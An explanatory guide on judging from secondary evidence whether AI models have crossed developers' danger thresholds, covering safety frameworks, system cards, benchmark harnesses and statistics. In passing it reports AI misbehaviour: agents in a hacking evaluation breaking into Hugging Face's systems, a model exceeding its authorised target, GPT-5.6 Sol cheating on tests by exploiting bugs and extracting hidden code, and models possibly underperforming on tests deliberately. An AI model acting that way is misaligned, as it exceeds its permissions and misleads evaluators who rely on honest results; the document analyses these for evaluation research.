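# Judging whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold from secondary or self-reported evidence

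## What the judgement is and why it is often made without testing

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer's policy, a law or a contract calls for a change. AI developers have published such thresholds since 2023, mostly for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into critical computer systems. The people who must decide whether a system has crossed one often cannot run the system. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the company's own tests from the previous few days and the assessments of unnamed experts, but gives no scores. A regulator or customer could not test Astra and still had to decide whether to act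 on the claim.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. This time the company described tests and results, all of them its own. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, thought the disclosure unusually good but objected that Critical "is OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI."

### Thresholds and what follows from crossing them

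OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of danger it tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level needs them while it is still in development. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. With Astra, OpenAI paused the internal work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and later restricted the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that by 18 August the company was rewriting the framework while applying it.

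Anthropic attaches different consequences to its thresholds. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July has a row on the automation of AI research. One of the two ways to cross that threshold is for AI to have roughly doubled the pace of progress in AI capabilities (the acceleration threshold). At that point Anthropic plans, among other things, to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have at least one outside party review its published account of the risks. Many of these plans come from a public list of goals, which GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic describes as "no hard commitments".

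Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes them from version 3.0 of the company's framework. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. METR counts Google DeepMind among the developers whose policies set conditions for halting both deployment and development.

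These policies began as voluntary promises but now have some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that defines their thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both regimes. A wrong judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore put a company in breach of the law, or wrongly clear a company that is in breach.

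### Danger thresholds and maturity levels

Developers set a danger threshold by describing a plausible route to a catastrophe, which they call a threat model, and asking what a system would have to be able to do for that route to work. A maturity level can be defined without mentioning harm. It is a place on a general scale of progress, such as a stage on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that matches people across most intellectual work.

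General ability and dangerous capabilities do not always go together. A model trained to find software flaws could cross a cyber threshold while being mediocre at nearly everything else, and a broadly competent model could lack the practical laboratory knowledge that crossing a biological threshold requires. A headline claim that a firm has reached AGI is therefore evidence that its model has crossed a danger threshold, but it is not conclusive without an argument linking general ability to that particular danger.

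OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, suggested common thresholds for the industry based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside other evaluations. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. A single general measure would make firms easier to compare if outsiders could check it, but at present they cannot. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI's published values come from the company's internal code. According to the same report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. An outsider would first have to establish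 a model's perplexity and then still argue what that value implies about how dangerous the model is.

### Who has to judge

Regulators are the obvious judges, since they must compare what a developer promised with what it did. Government safety institutes sometimes test a model themselves and sometimes have only the developer's account. Stelling and colleagues add investors, who want to know their exposure, and firms that build products on someone else's model and may inherit its liabilities. Investors have a growing stake, as thezvi noted in October 2026 in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed its registration for a stock-market listing. If two companies make a payment or a licence depend on a stated capability, they will also need to agree on whether it exists.

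Developers' own safety policies can give them reason to judge rivals' systems, which they do not control. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must announce the change, keep its protections stronger than the competitor's and be satisfied that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Anthropic's policy also contains commitments that apply only where the company can be confident that other developers are doing the same. In its November proposal, OpenAI admitted that it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards.

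Journalists also make this judgement, if only in choosing a headline, and their readers are one step further from the system. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relayed the Critical finding with quotations from OpenAI's own post but added no independent test. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a machine-written Swedish item of 19 November, is another step removed. It relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its source note for that report lists only the headline and the introduction. Such an item is a good reason to look for Anthropic's own statement, but it is very weak evidence about any model.

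### Why testing is often out of reach

Direct testing means running the system itself on tasks chosen by the person who must judge it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes how developers do this. They may compare a new model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with those of an older model they already consider safe. They may test for one skill, such as laboratory technique, if experts think that lacking it is what stops most would-be attackers. The most demanding method is to simulate a large part of an attack. Novices attempt a mock version of the steps, some with the model and some without, and the developer measures how much the model improves their success rate.

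Even the developer has to interpret the results of such tests. OpenAI's automated evaluations measure proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of the capability the threshold names. An internal committee then reaches what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI also treats any single round of capability elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, as a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone who relies on secondary evidence (anything learned about a system without testing it) has to make the same uncertain inference, but with more steps.

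The most obvious obstacle to testing a model is that it may not be on sale. Astra was not on sale in August 2026, and that November *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model OpenAI was holding back until it met the company's safety standards. A developer can use such a model internally for months, and some thresholds specifically concern internal use.

When outsiders can test a model, they usually do so by invitation. OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluation if the company deems that a deployment warrants it, and "when available and feasible". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation that would make testing mandatory. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and evaluators would have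 access like that of employees. How much each reviewer gets to see varies a great deal.

The public version of a model differs from the system to which the threshold applies, so outsiders cannot test that system by buying an ordinary subscription. OpenAI's published results for Astra on recent software flaws reflect a special access programme for cyber defenders, and the default version behaves differently. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, so a member of the public who tried to measure its hacking ability would mostly measure its refusals. OpenAI's framework avoids this by calling for tests on a version that almost never refuses, but outsiders rarely get access to one.

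Some tests are too dangerous to run, or illegal. OpenAI writes that its framework has no High or Critical threshold for nuclear capability partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Cyber tests are also risky. In July 2026, AI agents running one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since cut its training clusters off from the live internet. An independent tester without comparable containment could repeat the accident.

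A test can also be too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. A perfect score shows only a model's minimum ability, so the benchmark can't distinguish a model just over a threshold from one far beyond it. OpenAI also worried that Astra's training data might have included the answers, so it built an internal version of the benchmark from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. It then had experts work with the model on a hardened browser and operating system. An outsider with full access to Astra but only the public benchmark would have learned much less.

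For a few thresholds, there is no model to test. Anthropic's acceleration threshold concerns how fast a company or a whole field is improving its systems, and whether the likely cause is automation rather than more staff and computing power. OpenAI's similar threshold is met when a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. The evidence for either threshold is in company records of what staff worked on, how much computing power they used and how quickly results arrived. Outsiders see only what the company releases.

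### What developers publish

Most secondary evidence starts in one of three kinds of document. One is the safety framework, the standing policy that defines the thresholds and the response to each. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a safety framework, and nine of those frameworks included capability thresholds. Frameworks change often, so the version matters. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

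A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, results and safeguards. The card can come out after the claim it supports. On 1 September, for example, OpenAI declared Astra to be Critical and promised further detail in a card at launch. The card also contains only part of the evidence, because the fuller capabilities report goes to OpenAI's internal committee and the framework allows the company to redact or summarise what it makes public.

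A risk report is a periodic argument about the danger from all of a developer's models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic commits to one every three to six months, according to GovAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It gives the evidence for each claim, along with a section on limitations. The published version has redactions.

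All three are developers' reports about their own systems. They still count as evidence, since the developer has run the tests and nobody else may have. But Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found a median score of 18%, and commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

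### Two ways to be wrong

A judge can wrongly conclude that a system has not crossed a threshold (a missed crossing) or that it has (a false alarm). OpenAI addresses both errors when it asks for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". False alarms lower precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and missed crossings lower recall, the share of real crossings that the evaluations catch. When the evidence is ambiguous, a judge who requires less of it before declaring a crossing will miss fewer crossings but raise more false alarms.

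A missed crossing and a false alarm harm different people. After a missed crossing, a dangerous system runs without the safeguards that everyone had agreed it would need, and the public bears most of the risk. A false alarm delays a product and restricts useful work. OpenAI acknowledged that its extra checks on Astra would sometimes stop legitimate cyber defence, which is justified only if the danger is real. A false alarm can also reduce safety. Under the clause about competitors in OpenAI's own framework, the company could weaken its safeguards if it wrongly concluded that a rival had released a Critical system without protection.

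The judgement follows a rough order. Judges begin by restating the threshold in terms that evidence could settle, then check what the developer's report discloses and decide how far to believe it. Next they look for evidence that depends less on the developer, such as scores on other tests, trends across models, what the system has produced, incidents, and the absence of reports where they would expect some. They weigh the opinions of staff and outside experts, and statements from any reviewers who saw confidential data. Then they choose a standard of proof, which is how probable a crossing must be before they treat it as having happened. They also decide whether to act on a crossing that nobody can yet rule out, as OpenAI did in August. Judging Anthropic's acceleration threshold takes nearly all of these steps, since an outsider cannot test it at all.

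## Stating the threshold so that evidence can settle it

OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Two judges could agree on everything a model had done and still disagree about whether an office network with current software but no security staff was reasonably hardened. More evidence about the model would not resolve this, because they disagree about what the threshold means. They have to agree on the meaning first, preferably before they know the results.

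Developers run into the same difficulty with their own wording. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that significantly help capable teams to make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that this wording, taken literally, already applied to "many models". But it argued that a literal reading did not match the risks its policy was about, and it judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic may be right about what it intended, but an outsider with the same facts and only the policy to go by could reasonably have concluded that the model had crossed it.

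### Three types of threshold

A threshold can concern what a model is able to do, how much harm it adds, or how fast AI is progressing. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use. These are the main examples, in paraphrase:

| Type | Example | What a judge must establish | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI, High (cyber) | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None |
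| Capability | OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or it plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | None |
| Added harm | Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Pace | Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |

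The wording of the cyber thresholds has stayed stable. The paper quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and version 3.1 (2026) contains the same sentence. OpenAI repeated its definition of Critical when it announced its concerns about Astra in August. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian report from November on a later OpenAI model, gives essentially the same definition, although OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting its framework.

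Capability thresholds are the easiest to settle, since one well-documented demonstration can show that a model has an ability. But a threshold defined by ability may not match the harm a model can do. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level requires a model to automate attacks, when a model could greatly strengthen human attackers well before that. OpenAI's wording is a little broader, since it gives automation as one way of removing bottlenecks. But it names no other way, so a judge would have to decide whether, say, tripling the output of human hackers counts as removing a bottleneck.

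Added harm is much harder to establish. For each kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. They subtract the same product for a world without AI, then add up the differences across all kinds of attack. They estimate that a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of harm a year.

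About 73% of that total comes from phishing and other routine crime. This share would count towards a threshold on total annual harm but hardly at all towards one on single catastrophes, and the phrase "severe scale" in Google's level could mean either. The inputs are also the authors' own estimates, scaled to a global cost of cybercrime that could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Most of this uncertainty would remain even with perfect knowledge of the model.

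Pace thresholds depend on what has happened as well as on what a model can do. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only once a model "has been used" to speed up AI development, so a model that nobody uses cannot cross it. Its separate automation level applies to a model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at comparable cost. If computing power were scarce, a model could cross the automation level without a jump in progress. The acceleration level requires progress to speed up "substantially" but gives no number, whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace. Anterola and colleagues propose looking for a break from a baseline trend.

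### The same facts on different sides of a line

In April 2026, two models took the same test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, but fell under different rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, according to a later evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic's policy required no response to this result, because version 3.0 had dropped cyber as a category. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but outsiders could not accuse it of ignoring a cyber threshold in its policy.

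The choice of measure also mattered. Both models averaged 22 of 32 steps, so a threshold based on average progress would not have distinguished between them.

OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's cyber level can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws in widely used software, but defenders use it to repair most of those flaws before criminals exploit them. The model would cross OpenAI's threshold because it has the ability, but it might not cross Google's because expected harm might not reach a severe scale. Anterola and colleagues leave defensive uses out of their main estimate. When they assume that defenders cancel 75% of the added harm from routine crime, the total falls from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

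### Which model, how often and compared with what

A claim needs to name the exact model and give a date. One product name can cover several systems. The Insider reports that on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, so a claim about "GPT-6" would leave unclear which result mattered. Results for one model can also change. The AI Security Institute first reported three completions in ten for Mythos Preview, and later reported six.

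The claim must also specify whether safeguards are on. Google DeepMind first assesses what a model could do without mitigations, then asks whether mitigations reduce the remaining risk enough. This order is better for a capability threshold because someone who stole the model could remove its safeguards. Comparisons are hard to interpret when they mix results with and without safeguards. When it launched Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", against 0% for Astra. OpenAI's sentence applies that condition only to Sol, so it leaves unclear whether Astra was also tested without production safeguards.

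The threshold also needs a success rate. A business that wants software to do a job unattended may need it to succeed nearly every time, but a danger threshold can reasonably use a low rate because an attacker can often try again. If a model completes an attack in one run out of five and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Anterola and colleagues propose that stronger safeguards should apply once a model's completion rate on the simulated network is distinguishable from zero. They would fix the harness (the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory), the number of trials and a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The number of trials limits what the result can show, and the budget matters because performance rose by up to 59% as it increased from 10 million to 100 million tokens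 and was still rising.

They would then calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, the range of true success rates compatible with the count. For two successes in ten, the range runs from about 3% to 56%. Requiring the bottom of the interval to be above zero does not prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter, as they intend, because any success meets that requirement. One success in ten puts the bottom at about 0.25%. A judge who wants that protection should require the bottom to exceed some positive rate, such as 1%.

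A small number of failures is even less informative. By the same method, no successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. The paper lists models with this result as succeeding less than 5% of the time, but 95% confidence in that would require 59 failures in a row.

Finally, a claim about how much a model helps users or adds to harm needs a baseline. OpenAI's High level for biological weapons compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021. Google compares its model with a world without generative AI. A new model that only matches a rival's public one could add a great deal by either baseline, but almost nothing compared with what is already on sale. Google DeepMind does consider rivals' models, but only when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

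### How the harness changed Astra's score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two main results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's context management. That harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

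Astra's best scores in the two harnesses came at different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the harness with OpenAI's context management. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the second harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already objected to the standard harness in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves too, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to keep working out the game afresh. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that its settings match how people use its products. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a common interface allows fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI ought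 to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports both scores and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Both sides have a point, because they measure different things. The standard harness is better for comparing models, and the other harness is better for judging what Astra can do in a product. For a danger threshold, the relevant harness is the best one a capable attacker could plausibly build. OpenAI's Critical definition supports this, since it refers to a "tool-augmented model".

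A score is easy to misuse when it is reported without the harness that produced it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, found that news coverage, including her own outlet's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. In a fair comparison, Astra's lead was 55 percentage points rather than 92. That is still a very large improvement, but anyone who had set the threshold at 90% would have reached a different verdict.

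### How the treatment of cheating changed Sol's time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways:

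| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If a contract took effect at a horizon of 50 hours, Sol would fall short of that threshold under the usual rule but pass it under either of the other two rules.

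Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the threshold concerns useful work, because the user does not get the work they asked for. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids that problem, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes would be wrong for a threshold on software engineering, though the ability to extract hidden code is relevant to a threshold on hacking. METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

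### A threshold rewritten

Take the part of OpenAI's Critical level that concerns unknown flaws. "Many", "hardened" and "without human intervention" all need a definite meaning. A judge might rewrite it like this:

> On 1 September 2026, Astra, with its refusals removed and access to a professional attacker's tools, could find unknown flaws, including some of the most serious kind, in at least five of eight named, fully updated critical systems. It could turn these flaws into working exploits in at least two of ten attempts per system, on a fixed computing budget and with no human help after the first instruction.

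The numbers are the judge's choice. Someone else might prefer three systems or six, but the two of them would then know exactly what they disagreed about. The judge can now list the signs in advance:

| Part of the claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws | Maintainers confirm that the flaws are new | The model finds only flaws that were already public |
| Working exploits | An outside tester reproduces them on updated software | They fail outside the developer's own set-up |
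| Many systems | Successes on several unrelated products | Successes on one product despite equal effort on the others |
| No human help | Complete logs from the first instruction to the exploit | Success stops when experts no longer pick targets or repair failed attempts |

The list can be applied to evidence about GPT-6 Cyber. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports OpenAI's statement that its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI also said that the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. If a similar claim were made about GPT-6 Cyber, this would be good evidence of unknown flaws, partly because Mozilla assessed some of them. However, it would cover only two of the eight systems, and "researchers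 used the model" doesn't specify how much of the work the researchers did.

Strong evidence against the rewritten claim would not be enough to show that a model was below Critical, because OpenAI's definition also covers a model that can plan and execute novel attacks when given a high-level goal. A judge would need to state that ability as a separate claim and have evidence against both claims.

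### Whether precision invites gaming

A drawback of precise claims is that a developer who knows the test, the budget and the pass mark can optimise for them. If crossing the threshold brings prestige or payment, the developer will want a high score, and OpenAI itself notes that commercial developers tune harnesses to each model. If crossing brings costly safeguards, a low score is more convenient. For example, if the threshold is success within 100 million tokens, a developer could stay below it with a model that needs 200 million to succeed.

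Vague wording doesn't remove this incentive, though. It lets the developer choose an interpretation after seeing the results, which is harder for outsiders to detect than a change in test scores. It is better to judge the model against the threshold as written and treat each test as evidence. A pass just over the test's budget would then still count as evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

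Judges can also use several tests and replace those that stop being informative. Anterola and colleagues reject the hacking benchmark Cybench because models already score about 93% on it, and OpenAI's internal version of another benchmark because it is not independent. They also propose a series of thresholds, from completing a simulated attack to breaking into hardened targets, so that the judgment depends less on any one pass mark. Keeping some test tasks secret makes it harder to train for them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether those tasks measure what the threshold describes.

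## Checking what a developer's report discloses

Once a judge has restated the threshold, the first place to look for evidence is usually the developer's system card. A typical card gives test scores and a conclusion about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Readers need more than the scores to check the reasoning that connects the two. A missing detail can leave outsiders unable to tell whether the conclusion follows, though it doesn't mean that the conclusion is false or the developer dishonest.

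### What a low score assumes

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions developers make when they infer from low test scores that a model is safe. They assume that the evaluators considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, chose test tasks that are good proxies for the dangerous ones, and drew out the model's full ability.

A low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the test could not do the dangerous task either. For example, a model's failure to troubleshoot virology experiments is not reassuring if an attacker could take a route that avoids the troubleshooting. To support a claim that a model has crossed the threshold, there must be reason to think that a model that passes the test can do the dangerous task, or nearly do it. A model might answer every multiple-choice question about pathogens correctly and still be unable to guide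 a beginner through the laboratory work.

The assumption about full ability matters only for a verdict of "not crossed". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as having Critical abilities "with the right tools and access". If Astra had shown these abilities with poor tools, the case that it had crossed the threshold would have been even stronger.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, given enough expertise and access to versions of the model without safety training. They see no current way to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, which might find ways to cause harm that no human considered or deliberately do badly on tests. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, for example that milder warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them.

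One proposal is for regulators to require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if outside experts find the defence inadequate. According to the same proposal, nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict regulator might have to stop a project whatever its tests showed. Someone assessing a developer's report can still use the proposal's list of assumptions without imposing that penalty, by writing down what the report's conclusion assumes and checking which of those assumptions the developer defends.

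### The STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in August 2025, is a much more detailed checklist that draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though many also suit cyber tests. Each criterion earns full credit, half credit or none. Only information in the card itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for a figure that readers would have to find in the benchmark's original paper. A high score means that outsiders can scrutinise the tests, but the tests may still be bad. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

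The first three criteria concern relevance to the threat. Developers should name the capability each test measures and the type of attacker and kind of weapon they have in mind. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the score bears on the threshold. They should also state which scores would be strong evidence for or against the capability, and whether they chose those scores before testing. They should include a sample question and answer.

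*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether the test required a model to recall facts or to plan.

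Nine criteria cover how the developer built and graded the test. The developer should report the number of questions, the answer format, the source of the answer key and any departure from the benchmark's usual method. If people graded the answers, the developer should give their qualifications, how often they agreed with each other and whether they knew which answers came from a model. If a model graded them, the developer should name it, give its instructions and say whether anyone compared its grades with an expert's. Automated graders can favour models from their own family. Without these details, a reader can't rule out that a faulty key or a lenient grader produced the score, and can't safely compare it with other models' scores.

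The o3 report shows how a test's format can hide a difference between two models. On a virology test that asked for a single correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but a reader of the report alone could easily have concluded that the models' knowledge of virology had stalled.

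Elicitation has three criteria. Developers should identify the version they tested and, if they released a different one, estimate how much the two differ in ability. They should state which safeguards were on and how hard testers tried to get around them. They should also describe the prompts, tools, number of attempts and compute limits. Without these details, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused to answer or that it had too little help, so the reader can't conclude that the model is below the threshold. Testing only a version without safeguards doesn't fully solve this, because the training that removes refusals sometimes lowers performance. In one OpenAI report, the version with safeguards scored higher on two tests.

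Under the three criteria on results, a report should give suitable summary figures, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and scores under other test conditions. The average describes typical behaviour, but the maximum may matter more, since a single dangerous answer could be enough to cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a model averages 47.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. With better supporting software, more computing power and the best of five answers, the average rises to 63.7%. If the threshold were 60%, readers who were given only the first figure would wrongly conclude that the model had not crossed it.

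Five criteria deal with baselines. If the developer compares the model with people, it should report how many took part, their expertise, how it recruited them, their scores, and the time and resources they had. Poorly motivated experts score lower than they could, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If the developer makes no human comparison, it should explain why and offer another kind of comparison. Without any comparison, a reader can't connect a score to a threshold that mentions novices or experts.

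Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its performance was worrying. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini did, so that comparison is biased in Gemini's favor.

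### The result that would have changed the conclusion

The last five criteria concern interpretation. Developers should explain how each piece of evidence contributed to the conclusion, predict how performance might improve in the near future, state how long the safety team had to consider the results, and describe any serious disagreements. They should also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must disclose whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

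This last item was missing from all three reports that Reed and colleagues examined. Without it, a developer can explain away a worrying score, and an outsider can't tell this from an honest change of mind.

McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a good statement. Before testing, the developer tells two government institutes that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. Two of these conditions are that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks and that it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. A reader can then compare the results with the rule.

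Developers already do parts of this. Reed and colleagues note that Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests and that OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally, but neither told readers which combination of results would have changed the overall verdict. Developers can reasonably reply that the science is too young for rigid rules and that they need to weigh the evidence as a whole. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results, which the developer may later revise with an explanation.

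Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy seems to place less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out, and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An overall assessment can take more of the evidence into account, but outsiders will find it harder to work out what would have changed its conclusion.

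Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of the model without safeguards was tested on its ability to run influence campaigns and scored within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets.

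Both are good reasons for doubt, but Anthropic must have known about the simulated targets before it ran the test. An easy test can still be useful, since failing it is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. A pass should lead to a harder test, and readers should treat the question as open until someone runs one.

### Applying the checklist to a biology section

The same card, dated 1 September 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model had crossed its CB-1 threshold, which concerns meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold for functionally replacing rare expert talent".

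*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post by outside reviewers on the forum LessWrong, examines the evidence for the CB-2 verdict. The table draws on both the card and the review:

| Status | Item | Bearing on the CB-2 verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Separate automated tests for CB-1 and CB-2, the latter including a task on designing RNA sequences | Readers can see which tests Anthropic considers relevant |
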